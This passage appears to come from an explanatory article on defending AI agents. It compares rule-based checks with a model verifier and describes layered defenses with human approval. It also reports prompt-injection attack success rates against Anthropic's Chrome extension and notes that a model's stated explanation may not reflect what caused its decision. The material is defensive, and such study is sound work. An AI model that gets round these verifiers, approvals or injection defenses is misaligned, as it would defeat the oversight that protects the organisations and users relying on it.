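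Code is easier to audit than a model because it makes the same decision whenever it is given the same labels and rules, and it can log the rule it applied. A model can generate an explanation with its decision, but the explanation may not describe what caused the decision. The verifier's quoted policy clause is a useful compromise, because an auditor can at least check whether the clause exists and applies.

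### Combining the layers

Ahad and colleagues recommend running the data-flow rules first and the verifier second. The system automatically rejects a plan if the verifier judges it unsafe with confidence above 0.85, and sends borderline cases to a person. In their test, only four of the ten "unsafe" verdicts were above that threshold, so with the verifier alone, a person would have had to review the other six plans. If the rules had run first, only the plan with the shareable link would have needed review.

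Companies already combine several layers of defense. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses strict operator instructions, a technique that marks untrusted text, detection models and FIDES. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an attacker that combined many known techniques. With Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. An additional layer can therefore add almost no protection until someone measures and improves it. Even then, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

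Some decisions need a person's approval however well the software performs. Several of the policies in Ahad and colleagues' scenarios name the approver: a change board for new access rights, a data protection officer for combining staff records that could identify someone, and the chief information security officer for sending security alerts to an outside address. The employee who made the request can't give that approval. A model can recognise that a plan falls under such a policy, and ordinary code can check the record for the right person's approval before the first agent starts.
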